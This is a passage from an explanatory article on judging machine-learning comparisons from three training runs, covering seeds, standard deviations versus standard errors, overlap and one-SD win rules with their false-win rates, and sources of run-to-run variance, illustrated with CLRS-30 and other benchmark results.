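# Judging whether a method beats a baseline from three training runs

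## What three training runs tell you about a method

Machine learning researchers usually judge a new method by training it and an established method (the baseline) on the same task, then comparing their scores on test data not used in training. Running the same training code twice gives different scores, because a neural network starts from random weights and is trained on examples in random order. Many papers therefore report the average score from several runs of each method, often three, with a ± figure. Readers use these two numbers to decide whether one method is better than another, worse, or about the same.

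*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022) contains a typical case. Its benchmark, CLRS-30, trains neural networks to imitate thirty textbook algorithms on small inputs and then tests them on inputs four times larger. On Bellman-Ford, an algorithm that finds shortest paths from one starting point in a graph, two network designs scored as follows:

| Method | Test score, mean ± standard deviation |
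|---|---|
| Pointer graph network (PGN) | 92.99% ± 0.34 |
| Message-passing neural network (MPNN) | 92.01% ± 0.28 |

The MPNN passes information between every pair of points in the graph, while the PGN passes it only along connections that the input and the algorithm's intermediate steps mark as relevant. The captions of the validation plots list three seeds, and the test scores come from the same training procedure, so each test score probably also comes from three runs. The paper counts the row as a win for the PGN because its mean minus its standard deviation (92.65) is still higher than the MPNN's mean. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) lists a higher score than either, 100.00, for a later model, FloydNet, on the same task.

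The PGN did better on average in these runs, but it is unclear whether it would still do better over many new runs of both designs.

### The vocabulary, on six numbers

The benchmark paper doesn't report individual scores, so this example uses invented ones that reproduce its figures exactly: 92.65, 92.99 and 93.33 for PGN, and 91.73, 92.01 and 92.29 for MPNN.

A **seed** is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the data order. A **run** is one complete training and evaluation, which gives one score. Runs with the same seed can still give different scores. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) lists sources of variation that seeding doesn't control on graphics processors, including parallel scheduling and the order of floating-point sums. *Error bars*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, adds that such rounding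 differences can matter as much as a new random initialisation.

The **mean** of the PGN's runs, x̄, is 92.99. It estimates the true mean μ, the average over infinitely many runs. The **sample standard deviation** s measures how far single runs scatter, and it estimates σ, the true run-to-run standard deviation. Calculating s means squaring each run's distance from the mean, adding the squares, dividing by n − 1, where n is the number of runs, and taking the square root. For the PGN, the distances are −0.34, 0 and 0.34, and their squares add up to 0.2312. Dividing by 2 gives 0.1156, and the square root gives s = 0.34.

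Python's NumPy library divides by n when calculating a standard deviation, unless the user sets ddof=1 to divide by n − 1. With three runs, dividing by n instead of n − 1 multiplies the result by √(2/3), so the PGN's 0.34 becomes 0.28, the same figure printed for the MPNN. *Stability of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a formula that divides by four for five seeds, while Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, states that the ± across seeds uses n. Krestnikov's 59.0% ± 0.8 over four seeds would be ± 0.9 with n − 1. The CLRS-30 paper doesn't specify a divisor in its win rule.

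The **standard error** is the uncertainty of the mean, s/√n. For the PGN it is 0.34/√3 = 0.196, and for the MPNN 0.162.

From here on, figures labeled "derived" assume independent runs, normally distributed scores, the same σ for both methods, and s computed with divisor n − 1.

A **t statistic** divides an estimate's distance from some reference value by the estimate's standard error. For a single mean, t = (x̄ − μ)/(s/√n). If s equalled σ exactly, t would follow the normal bell curve and stay within ±1.96 in 95% of experiments; Gundersen (2021), in *Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals*, builds the usual large-sample interval from that number. With three runs s is a rough estimate, and t follows a much wider curve, Student's t distribution with n − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom. On that curve the chance that t lies between −c and c has a simple form:

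P(|t| < c) = c / √(c² + 2)

Setting this probability to 0.95 gives c = 4.30, so a **95% confidence interval** for the mean is x̄ ± 4.30 s/√3, or x̄ ± 2.48 s (derived). The PGN's interval is 92.15 to 93.83, and the MPNN's is 91.31 to 92.71. The 95% describes the procedure. If many laboratories repeated the experiment and each computed an interval, 95% of those intervals would contain μ.

The gap between the methods also has a t statistic. The gap is 0.98 and its standard error is √(0.34²/3 + 0.28²/3) = 0.254, so t = 3.85. When two methods are equally good and each has three runs, t falls outside ±2.78 in 5% of experiments (derived). Concluding that the methods differ in those cases is a **false positive**. **Power** is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist. If σ is 0.31, the pooled value of the two standard deviations, and the PGN is truly better by the same 0.31 points, only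 16% of experiments with three runs per method would pass the 2.78 threshold (derived). Other tests have other thresholds, and judging by whether the ± bars overlap has its own error rates.

### What the ± covers

The figure after the ± in the CLRS-30 row is a standard deviation, which describes how much one run differs from another. More runs give a better estimate of the standard deviation but do not make it smaller, whereas the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. A reader who takes 92.99 ± 0.34 to mean that the true average lies between 92.65 and 93.33 has confused the two.

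The formula above shows how good that reading is with three runs. The interval x̄ ± s contains μ whenever |t| is below √3, and √3/√5 = 0.77, so it succeeds 77% of the time. The same bar behaves differently at other sample sizes (all derived):

| Runs | x̄ ± s/√n contains μ | x̄ ± 2s/√n contains μ | x̄ ± s contains μ | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 82% | 77% | 2.48 s |
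| 5 | 63% | 88% | 91% | 1.24 s |
| 10 | 66% | 92% | 99% | 0.72 s |

In large samples, the true mean lies within one standard error of the sample mean about two-thirds of the time and within two standard errors 95% of the time, according to the Edinburgh notes. With three runs, both rates are much lower.

Papers also use ± for standard errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) gives one algorithm's return on a simulated hopping robot as 2790 ± 62, where 62 is the standard error over five trials, so the standard deviation is about 139. The Edinburgh notes recommend the standard deviation for showing how much future training runs will vary, and warn that papers are sometimes unclear about which figure they report.

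Even as a description of scatter, x̄ ± s is imprecise when it comes from three runs. A fourth run varies randomly, and so does the mean of the first three, so the difference between them has standard deviation σ√(4/3). The fourth run lands inside x̄ ± s only 52% of the time (derived), though a reader familiar with the normal distribution would expect 68%.

### How poorly three runs fix the spread

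Every interval so far leans on s, and s is the weakest number in the row. With three runs, the quantity 2s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, which is an exponential curve. That gives another short formula:

P(s < kσ) = 1 − e^(−k²)

s falls below half of σ (k = ½) in 22% of experiments and below σ itself (k = 1) in 63%, so three runs usually make a method look steadier than it is. It falls below 0.16σ in 2.5% of experiments and above 1.92σ in another 2.5%, so the 95% interval for σ runs from 0.52 s to 6.3 s (derived). For the PGN's s of 0.34, that is 0.18 to 2.1 points. The lead of 0.98 is more than five standard deviations if σ is 0.18, but less than half of one if σ is 2.1. Five runs narrow the interval to between 0.60 s and 2.9 s, and ten to between 0.69 s and 1.8 s.

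Three runs seldom show that one method is more stable than another, though authors sometimes read a smaller ± that way. If two methods share the same σ, the chance that one sample standard deviation is at least k times the other is 2/(1 + k²), or 20% for k = 3 (derived). On CLRS-30's matrix-chain task, the MPNN has ± 1.40 and the PGN ± 0.49. Two methods with the same σ would show a ratio at least that large in 22% of comparisons.

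*Attention at Absolute Zero* reports the mean, lowest and highest scores of three seeds for depth-first search on CLRS-30 as 72.97 (70.80–74.76), so the middle run scored 3 × 72.97 − 70.80 − 74.76 = 73.35. The standard deviation is 2.0, and the 95% interval for the mean is 68.0 to 78.0. FloydNet's score without hints, listed beside it, is 75.10, which is well inside that interval.

*Phantom Gains* (2026) shows how a method's result can change sign from one seed to another. It audits methods that train a language model on its own output. For each seed, it counts how many of the same 175 problems the model learned to solve and how many it lost the ability to solve. A majority-vote method gained a net 9 problems with the first seed, then lost 10 and 6 with the others. STaR, which trains a model on its own successful reasoning, gained 8, 6 and 12. The 95% interval for the average net change is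 −27 to +23 problems for the majority-vote method and 1 to 16 for STaR. Even though STaR gained with all three seeds, the top of its interval is about fifteen times the bottom, so the size of its gain remains uncertain.

Three seeds can mislead. *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025) compares two ways of resampling data for ensembles of models over 100 seeds, and reports the results for seeds 1, 25 and 50 alongside the full result. The three seeds often disagree in sign. In one experiment, seed 1 mildly favours the new scheme, while the test over all 100 seeds firmly favours the other (p = 0.0005). The comparison covers only selected cases, so it doesn't measure how often three seeds mislead.

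### How three seeds became the custom

The choice of three runs doesn't seem to come from any calculation. The *Sequential Bootstrap* paper refers to a "Breiman-style 3-seed protocol", after the statistician Leo Breiman's 1996 work, so the habit may be older than deep learning. It probably persists mostly because more runs would take too much compute. A single CLRS-30 training run takes between one and thirty hours on one GPU, and testing five designs on thirty algorithms with three seeds already requires 450 runs. Ten seeds would require 1,500.

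Criticism of using so few runs began in deep reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and scores vary widely between runs. Henderson and colleagues tabulated the number of trials in seven well-known papers. Three used five trials, one used three, one used between three and nine, and two reported only the best few of their runs. They then ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over the whole of training gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. The split showed that five runs, more than many papers had, could produce a convincing difference between groups that differed only in their seeds. It did not show how often this happens, and any 5% test will flag identical groups one time in twenty.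 Henderson and colleagues declined to recommend a specific number of trials and pointed to power analysis instead.

Conferences responded with disclosure rules. NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, introduced a paper checklist in 2021, and its 2022 version asks simply whether authors reported error bars, for instance ones that show how scores vary over repeated runs with different seeds. The 2023 wording also admitted other information about statistical significance, and the 2024 version added detailed guidelines. In the NeurIPS template for 2026 the matter is item 7, which asks for error bars "suitably and correctly defined". Authors should state:

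- which sources of variation the bars capture, such as the data split or the initialisation
- how they calculated the bars, and under what assumptions
- whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error

Under the guidelines, one-sigma bars are acceptable if the paper labels them, but two-sigma bars are preferable to a 96% interval when nobody has checked that the errors are normal. With three runs, a two-sigma bar contains the true mean 82% of the time if sigma is the standard error and 93% of the time if it is the standard deviation (derived).

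Neither item 7 nor the 2026 NeurIPS reviewing guidelines set a minimum number of seeds. Under the guidelines, reviewers assess whether the experiments support the claims. Papers that omit the checklist are rejected without review, but answering "No" to an item is not by itself grounds for rejection. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) answers "No" to item 7 and reports averages over three seeds without error bars. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) answers "Yes" and gives the source of variation, the method and the measured coverage. Its nominal 95% intervals contain the true value 90.0% of the time with 50 seeds and 93.3% with 200. Even so, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* lists "How many seeds did you run, and why that many?" among reviewers' most common questions.

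Some researchers object to the checklist's rules on statistical reporting. Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, accepts the original 2021 question, since a reader may want to know whether a result is stable, but objects to the guidelines added later. Recht argues that the field's big advances came without careful statistics and that nobody has shown that the guidelines improve papers. The second complaint is fair, because the checklist was introduced without an experiment to test it. Recht also asks whom it helps to know how authors computed their error bars. It helps anyone who wants an interval for the mean. For example, if the PGN's 0.34 over three runs is a standard deviation, the 95% interval extends 0.84 points either side of the mean, and if it were a standard error, the interval would extend 1.46 points.

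## The overlap rule and how often it is wrong

Most readers of a results table judge whether one method beats another by checking whether their ± intervals overlap. This check has two versions, which can give different answers for the same pair of scores.

Under the **no-overlap rule**, a method wins only if the two intervals x̄ ± s do not touch, so the gap between the means must exceed the sum of the standard deviations, s₁ + s₂. Under the **one-SD margin rule**, a method wins if its mean exceeds the other mean by more than its own standard deviation, regardless of the other method's standard deviation. Under either rule, the comparison is a tie if neither method wins.

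### Who uses the two rules

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* defines the one-SD margin rule in an appendix. A network design wins on an algorithm if it beats all four rivals by that margin, loses if any rival beats it by that margin, and ties otherwise. The paper counts wins because the counts are less sensitive to outliers than average scores. On 21 of the 30 algorithms, one design wins outright.

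*TabM* (Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko, 2024) uses the same rule to rank models for tabular data on 46 datasets, usually with 15 seeds per model. On each dataset, the model with the best mean gets rank 1, and so does every model whose mean trails it by no more than the best model's standard deviation. The first model that trails by more gets rank 2 and becomes the reference for the models below it.

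In *Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression*, Rudenko, Bulgakov and colleagues (2026) compare 18 training objectives on 41 datasets, also with 15 seeds. They score methods by error and call one "significantly better" than another if its mean error plus its standard deviation is below the other's mean. By this rule, a plain network trained with quantile loss, which teaches it to predict a range of possible values, beats one trained with the standard squared-error objective on 21 datasets, ties on 15 and loses on 5.

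People usually apply the no-overlap rule out of habit, not from a written definition. Corotto (2020), in *Making the Error Bar Overlap Myth a Reality*, describes the common belief that the difference between two samples is statistically significant whenever their error bars do not overlap, and argues that this holds for no conventional type of error bar. Hashemi, Hashemi and Ryzhakov (2026), in *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces*, use a similar written rule. They train every model with three seeds and call a difference significant only if it exceeds twice the pooled standard deviation, √((s₁² + s₂²)/2). This is exactly the no-overlap rule if the two standard deviations are equal, and slightly stricter if they differ, because the pooled value is then larger than their average.

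### Three results under both rules

Three rows of the CLRS-30 test table show how the rules can lead to different conclusions. Floyd-Warshall finds the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a graph, and LCS Length finds the longest common subsequence of two strings. A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbouring point.

| Task | Best method | Runner-up | Gap | Best method's s | s₁ + s₂ | One-SD margin rule | No-overlap rule |
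|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman-Ford | PGN 92.99 ± 0.34 | MPNN 92.01 ± 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.62 | win | win |
| Floyd-Warshall | PGN 28.76 ± 0.51 | MPNN 26.74 ± 1.77 | 2.02 | 0.51 | 2.28 | win | tie |
| LCS Length | GAT 57.88 ± 1.02 | PGN 56.82 ± 0.21 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.23 | win | tie |

The calculations below assume that each score comes from three runs.

On Floyd-Warshall, the MPNN's runs vary more than three times as widely as the PGN's, but the one-SD margin rule doesn't account for this, so any lead above 0.51 points would have given the PGN the win. On LCS Length, the GAT wins by 0.04 points.

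Six of the 21 outright wins in the table, including these two, become ties under the no-overlap rule. The other four are breadth-first search, shortest paths in directed acyclic graphs, naive string matching and topological sorting. The PGN and the MPNN each have eight wins in the published count, but the no-overlap rule reduces the PGN to five and the MPNN to six.

### How often equal methods produce a winner

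The **false-win rate** is the chance that a rule names a winner when the two methods are equally good. It counts wins by either method, so the chance that one particular method, such as a paper's new method, wins by luck is half as large.

The one-SD margin rule is the easier of the two to work out. Each mean of n runs has standard deviation σ/√n, so the gap between two means has standard deviation σ√(2/n). Method A wins if the gap in its favour exceeds s_A. Dividing the gap by s_A√(2/n) gives a t statistic with n − 1 degrees of freedom, because only A's runs go into the estimate of σ. Method A therefore wins if t is above √(n/2). Method B wins in the mirror-image case, and both cannot win at once, so:

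false-win rate = P(|t| > √(n/2)), with n − 1 degrees of freedom

With three runs the threshold is √1.5 = 1.22, and the formula for two degrees of freedom gives 1 − 1.22/√(1.5 + 2) = 34.5% (derived), so two identical methods would produce a "win" in about one comparison out of three. The rate is 18.9% with five runs, 5.2% with ten and 1.6% with fifteen.

The CLRS-30 definition is harder to satisfy by luck because a design must beat four rivals instead of one. Even so, if all five designs were equally good and had three runs each, one of them would win outright on 18% of tasks (derived).

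For the no-overlap rule, it helps to compare the requirement with an ordinary t-test. With three runs per method, the t statistic for the gap is the gap divided by √((s₁² + s₂²)/3). The bars clear each other if the gap exceeds s₁ + s₂, which means:

|t| > √3 × (s₁ + s₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)

The right-hand side depends only on the ratio of the two standard deviations. It is √6 = 2.45 when they are equal and falls towards √3 = 1.73 when one is much larger than the other. A 5% test needs 2.78, so with three runs the bars can fail to overlap even when the difference does not pass the test. A fixed threshold of 2.45 would give false wins in 7.0% of comparisons, and one of 1.73 in 15.8%, so the overlap rule's false-win rate lies between the two.

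The exact rate takes one more step. Let g be the size of the gap between the two means, measured in units of σ. As P(s > kσ) = e^(−k²) with three runs, the chance that the two bars together are long enough to cover the gap is:

P(overlap) = e^(−g²) + √(π/2) · g · e^(−g²/2) · erf(g/√2)

Here erf is the error function, which gives areas under the normal curve. The first term is the chance that s₁ alone covers the gap. The second is the chance that s₁ falls short and s₂ covers the rest. For equally good methods, g is the size of a normally distributed quantity with mean zero and variance V = 2/3. Averaged over that distribution, the two terms become 1/√(1 + 2V) and V/((1 + V)√(1 + 2V)), and their sum simplifies:

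false-win rate = 1 − √(1 + 2V)/(1 + V)

With V = 2/3 this is 1 − √21/5 = 8.3% (derived). The rate is 21.6% with two runs, 3.5% with four and 1.6% with five. Compared with a 5% test, the no-overlap rule is therefore too lenient with two or three runs and too strict with four or more.

Both rates rise if the standard deviation uses divisor n instead of n − 1, because with three runs that shortens the bars to √(2/3) of their length. For the no-overlap rule, V rises to 1 and the false-win rate is 1 − √3/2 = 13.4%. For the one-SD margin rule, the threshold on t drops from 1.22 to 1 and the rate is 1 − 1/√3 = 42.3% (derived). The divisor used for CLRS-30 is unknown, so its false-win rate could be either 34.5% or 42.3% per pair of methods.

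These figures assume that the two methods are equally variable, and false wins are more common when they aren't. In the extreme case, the true means are equal, but one method gets the same score on every run and the other varies. With three runs, the no-overlap rule then gives a false win 22.5% of the time. Under the one-SD margin rule, the steady method wins whenever it is ahead, because its own standard deviation is zero. That happens half the time, however many runs there are. With three runs, the variable method wins another 11% of the time, for a total of 61% (derived).

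### How often the rules find a real difference

The same calculation gives the rule's power if the gap is centred on the true difference instead of zero. Suppose one method is truly better by 1σ and each method has three runs. The two terms of P(overlap) then average 0.426 and 0.338, so the bars don't overlap in 23.6% of experiments. This includes the 0.3% of experiments in which the bars don't overlap but the worse method is ahead, so the no-overlap rule correctly finds the better method in 23%. If the true gap is 2σ, it does so in 59%.

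The table shows how these numbers (all derived) change with the number of runs. The "equal" columns are false-win rates, and the others show how often the truly better method wins.

| Runs per method | No-overlap: equal | No-overlap: gap 1σ | No-overlap: gap 2σ | One-SD margin: equal | One-SD margin: gap 1σ | One-SD margin: gap 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.3% | 23% | 59% | 34.5% | 55% | 88% |
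| 5 | 1.6% | 13% | 56% | 18.9% | 54% | 93% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 4% | 54% | 5.2% | 52% | 98% |
| 15 | under 0.1% | 2% | 53% | 1.6% | 52% | 99% |

A sound test gains power with more data, but under the no-overlap rule, the chance of finding a 1σ difference falls from 23% to 2% as the number of runs grows from three to fifteen. Standard deviation bars don't shrink as runs are added. The measured gap approaches its true value and each s approaches σ, so with many runs the rule reliably finds a difference only if the true gap is larger than 2σ. With three runs, it sometimes detects a 1σ difference only because the estimates are noisy.

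The one-SD margin rule has the same flaw with a lower threshold, a true gap of 1σ. A method that is ahead by exactly that much passes the rule about half the time, however many runs there are.

A 1σ difference can be substantial. If you train each method once, a method whose mean score is 1σ higher wins 76% of the time, and one whose mean is 2σ higher wins 92% of the time (derived). An author who runs fifteen seeds and applies the no-overlap rule will usually record a 1σ difference as a tie, even though the better method wins about three out of four single-run comparisons.

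The low power also limits what we can conclude from a tie. Hashemi and colleagues write that three seeds can show that there is no large effect, but not that there is no effect at all. Even that claim is optimistic unless "large" means very large. Their threshold is at least as strict as the no-overlap rule, so with three seeds it misses a true 2σ difference at least 41% of the time. Under the no-overlap rule, the miss rate falls to 12% at 3σ and 2% at 4σ (derived).

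Whether a gap counts as significant can depend on how the pooled standard deviation is calculated, as one of the paper's own comparisons shows. Its model compresses the outline of an ink droplet into a few numbers, and the comparison tests whether two numbers do as well as five. For reconstructing missing video frames, the errors are 0.120 ± 0.001 with two numbers and 0.136 ± 0.010 with five. The paper gives the gap as 1.6 pooled standard deviations, which is not significant under its rule. The usual formula, applied to the printed figures, gives 2.25, which is significant. Leaving out the division by two inside the square root reproduces the 1.6.

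### What overlap means for other kinds of error bar

The rates above apply to bars that show standard deviations, and the same picture means something different if the bars show standard errors or confidence intervals. *Error bars in experimental biology* (Cumming, Fidler and Vaux, 2007) separates descriptive bars, such as the range and standard deviation, from inferential bars, such as the standard error and confidence interval, which are meant for comparing groups. According to *On the use of Error bars*, one of the paper's rules is to show standard errors or confidence intervals rather than standard deviations.

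Krzywinski and Altman (2013), in a *Nature Methods* column, show how much the p-value depends on the type of error bar. They take two samples of ten and scale each type of bar so that the two bars just touch. The p-value, which is the chance of a difference in sample means at least this large if the true means are equal, is 0.0003 for standard deviation bars, 0.17 for standard error bars and 0.005 for 95% confidence intervals. The next table adds the figures for three runs and the false-win rate for a reader who treats any gap between the bars as a win. The three p-values above come from the column, and the other figures are derived.

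| Bar shows | p-value if bars just touch, 3 runs | False-win rate of "no overlap means a win", 3 runs | p-value if bars just touch, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard error | 0.23 | 25.5% | 0.17 |
| One standard deviation | 0.07 | 8.3% | 0.0003 |
| Two standard errors | 0.047 | 5.7% | 0.011 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.005 |

The false-win rates come from the same formula as before, with a different V for each bar length. If a bar extends k sample standard deviations on either side of the mean, V = 2/(3k²). For a standard error bar, k = 1/√3, so V = 2 and the false-win rate is 1 − √5/3 = 25.5%.

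A gap between standard error bars is therefore weak evidence of a difference. Krzywinski and Altman note that with ten measurements the bars must be about one standard error apart for p to reach 0.05. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* gives the equivalent guideline that two independent means, each from at least ten measurements, differ at the 5% level if they are about three standard errors apart. With three runs, the means must be 3.9 standard errors apart (derived).

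For 95% confidence intervals, the error goes the other way. Bars that don't overlap are strong evidence of a difference, but overlapping bars don't show that the methods are equal. Krzywinski and Altman note that two such bars can overlap by as much as half and still indicate a significant difference. With three runs, each interval extends 4.3 standard errors from its mean, but a 5% test needs a gap of only 3.9 standard errors between the means. Each interval can therefore contain the other method's mean even though the difference is significant (derived).

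People often misread these bars. Krzywinski and Altman cite a survey that asked how far apart two means with error bars must be for p = 0.05, and only 22% of respondents came within a factor of two of the correct distance. According to *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing*, the respondents were researchers who publish in peer-reviewed journals, and they had trouble telling standard error bars from confidence intervals. The type of bar is also hard to guess. In the 2012 volume of *Nature Methods*, 45% of the error bars were standard deviations, 49% were standard errors, and 5% had no label.

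The student study also claims that standard deviation bars cannot be used to judge whether two treatments differ. That is true if the reader has only the plot, but a reader who also knows the number of runs can divide each standard deviation by √n and calculate the t statistic.

Rules of thumb about overlap also assume that the two groups have similar sizes and spreads. GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, gives a counterexample in which one sample has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and 10 measurements, and the other has mean 3, standard deviation 10 and 100 measurements. The confidence intervals don't overlap, yet GraphPad gives a p-value of 0.35. That p-value matches a t-test that assumes the same true spread in both groups, which is implausible when one standard deviation is ten times the other. A test without that assumption gives about 0.005 (derived), which agrees with the intervals,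 so the problem here is the test rather than the overlap rule. In machine learning, the same mismatch can arise when researchers compare fifteen runs of their method with three runs of a less stable baseline.

Corotto proposes drawing bars for which the overlap rule works. The method, which goes back to the statistician John Tukey, is to find the smallest significant gap between two means and extend a bar half that far on either side of each mean. Two bars then do not overlap exactly when the difference is significant. For two methods with three runs each, the smallest significant gap is 2.78 × s√(2/3) = 2.27 s, where s is the pooled standard deviation, so each bar should extend 1.13 s from its mean (derived). With five runs it should extend 0.73 s, and with ten, 0.47 s. Ordinary standard deviation bars are therefore about 12% too short at three runs and more than twice the right length at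 ten. For a table with many methods, Corotto bases the bars on a test that corrects for the number of comparisons.

Krzywinski and Altman recommend showing the individual values instead of bars when samples are as small as three. For two methods with three runs each, that means printing six numbers.

### Does the rule usefully ignore small gains?

The best argument for the one-SD margin rule is that it isn't meant to be a significance test. Gorishniy and colleagues explain that their ranks deliberately do not count small improvements as wins and can be read as tiers. Rudenko and colleagues similarly say the rule is meant to keep negligible gains on single datasets from counting as wins. This aim is sensible, because ranking by means alone would count a lead in the fourth decimal place as much as a lead of ten points.

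With fifteen runs, the rule sorts methods roughly this way. Two equal methods produce a winner in only 1.6% of comparisons. A method truly ahead by 0.5σ wins 12% of the time, and one ahead by 1.5σ wins 90% (derived). Rudenko and colleagues' label "significantly better" is also fair at this number of runs, since the false-win rate is below the usual 5%.

With three runs, the rule mostly fails at this sorting. It declares a win for one method or the other in 34.5% of comparisons between equal methods, and for the better method in 34% of comparisons when the true lead is 0.5σ and 75% when it is 1.5σ. A given method therefore wins 17% of the time when it has no lead, and twice as often when it has a 0.5σ lead, which the rule is supposed to ignore. The defence therefore works for the two papers on tabular data, but not for CLRS-30 if its test scores come from three runs.

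A second problem remains at any number of runs. The rule measures "small" against the run-to-run standard deviation and not against what a user would care about. The CLRS-30 table has clear examples:

- On breadth-first search, the MPNN scores 99.89 ± 0.05 and the PGN 99.63 ± 0.29. The gap is 0.26 points, and the MPNN wins.
- On Prim's algorithm, which finds the cheapest set of connections linking all the points in a graph, the MPNN scores 69.08 ± 7.56 and the PGN 63.33 ± 0.98. The gap is 5.75 points, and the result is a tie.

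Under the overlap rule, a lead 22 times as large counts for less because the MPNN's runs vary so much on Prim's algorithm. Some users may well prefer the PGN there because its results vary less, but calling the two means tied does not express that preference for reliability.

The word "tie" also covers two different situations. On task scheduling, the PGN and a simpler design called Deep Sets have almost identical mean scores, 84.89 and 84.84. On Prim's algorithm, the PGN and the MPNN tie because there isn't enough data to tell which is better. In *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms on multiple data sets*, Wainer (2022) warns that a non-significant result means only that the sample was too small to detect a difference, not that the two algorithms are equivalent.

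Wainer also proposes a tie rule with a much smaller margin. Two algorithms tie on a dataset if their means differ by no more than 0.4 times their average standard deviation, measured across cross-validation folds, which are repeated splits of the data into training and test parts. The rule is based on statistical power. If a researcher accepts a 30% risk of each kind of error, detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations takes about 30 measurements per algorithm, and most studies use between three and ten folds. This is a reason not to count a gap below 0.4 as a win, but it doesn't show that a larger gap is one. With three independent runs, two equally good methods differ by more than 0.4 pooled standard deviations in 65% of comparisons (derived).

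The tiers have a further weakness, because they depend on how noisy the leading method happens to be. Jarvis' march, an algorithm that finds the outer boundary of a set of points, shows this in the CLRS-30 table:

| Design | Score on Jarvis' march |
|---|---|
| GAT | 51.51 ± 10.25 |
| Deep Sets | 50.25 ± 0.81 |
| PGN | 49.19 ± 1.07 |
| MPNN | 34.86 ± 12.39 |

The GAT's lower limit is 41.26, so it fails to beat either Deep Sets or the PGN, and all three would share rank 1 in Gorishniy and colleagues' procedure. In the CLRS-30 count the PGN loses, because Deep Sets has a lower limit of 49.44, which clears the PGN by 0.25 points. The two papers compare pairs of methods in the same way but would rank the PGN differently. If the standard deviation of the GAT's three runs had been 1 instead of 10.25, the GAT would have beaten both designs, and neither would have reached the top tier.

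Authors who want to ignore small gains can do so more directly by choosing and stating the smallest gain that matters, in points, before they see the results.

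## Deciding what should vary between the runs

An error bar reflects only the sources of randomness that varied between runs. If three runs share one train/test split and one set of tuned settings, their error bar leaves out the variation that a different split or another round of tuning would cause, and adding more runs of the same kind won't capture it.

It is easy to hold something constant across runs by accident. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on how language models process images, used a seed that controlled the initial weights and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) but wasn't passed to the code that shuffles the training data, so all three runs used the examples in the same order. Passing it would have taken one more line of code. The paper discloses the fixed order and treats its ± as a lower bound.

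Suppose each score is the true mean plus an error F that all the runs share, because it comes from something fixed, plus an error V that is new in each run. The sample standard deviation estimates only σ_V, but the true uncertainty of a mean over n runs is:

√(σ_F² + σ_V²/n)

If the error that varies between runs and the error F that all runs share each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error estimated from three runs is 0.58, but the actual one is 1.15. With a hundred runs, the estimate falls to 0.10 but the actual standard error falls only to 1.00 (derived). A paired design runs both methods on the same split, which cancels the part of F that affects them equally.

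### Initial weights and data order

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues measured most of the sources of variation side by side on five tasks: classifying images, segmenting images, judging the sentiment of a sentence, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and predicting which peptides bind to an immune-system protein. For each source, they trained 200 times, redrawing only that source. Initial weights and data order contributed about equally.

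More recent language-model results are similar. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five runs of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation in loss of 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. Five runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely enough to rank these three values. But the values suggest that the two sources of variation overlap, since independent sources of that size would give a combined standard deviation of 0.0105.

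In *The FID Lottery* (2026), Dufour, Efros and Pérez measured the same thing for an image generator, using more runs. FID scores a generator by comparing 50,000 of its images with real ones, and lower is better. The average score was 34.74.

| What varied | Standard deviation of FID |
|---|---|
| Everything random in training (25 runs) | 0.438 |
| Only the random noise that this training method adds at each step | 0.336 |
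| Only the initial weights | 0.294 |
| Only the data order | 0.221 |
| Nothing except hardware effects (24 runs) | 0.047 |
| Only the random draws for generating images, with one trained model | 0.137 |

The largest source of variation here doesn't exist in many other training methods. The spread between runs stayed at roughly 1–2% of the score even with bigger models and longer training.

Dufour and colleagues advise readers to treat any FID gap below about 2% as inconclusive, but a gap above 2% is not necessarily conclusive. If σ is 0.438, two runs of the same recipe differ by more than 2% in about a quarter of cases, and a gap must reach 3.5% to be significant at the 5% level (derived).

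The spread also depends on the amount of training data. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports a seed standard deviation of 1.59 points for a classifier trained on 20% of the data and 0.73 points for one trained on 50%. Four seeds trained on all the data scored between 86.8% and 86.9%. The two standard deviations come from only two seeds each. With two runs, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation goes from 0.45 to 32 times the measured value (derived), so the trend is plausible but the numbers are very rough.

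### Hardware

In the FID experiment, rounding differences that seeding doesn't control made the final weights of identically seeded models differ by about 5–6% of their size. The standard deviation of their scores was only 0.047, a ninth of the full training spread and smaller than the noise from generating the images. Rounding mattered far less here than a new initialisation, though other tasks may be more sensitive to it.

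Bouthillier and colleagues got different results from different GPU models and PyTorch versions, so they kept each task on one type of machine. If a baseline was trained last year on an older cluster, some of the difference between it and a new method may come from the hardware or software, which varying the seed doesn't account for.

Some researchers remove the randomness altogether. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) fixes the initial weights, the data order and the GPU operations so that every run gives exactly the same model. This helps with debugging and auditing, but it does not make a comparison more certain. The fixed weights and order are still one arbitrary choice out of many, so their effect on the result has moved from V into F.

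### The train/test split and the hyperparameter search

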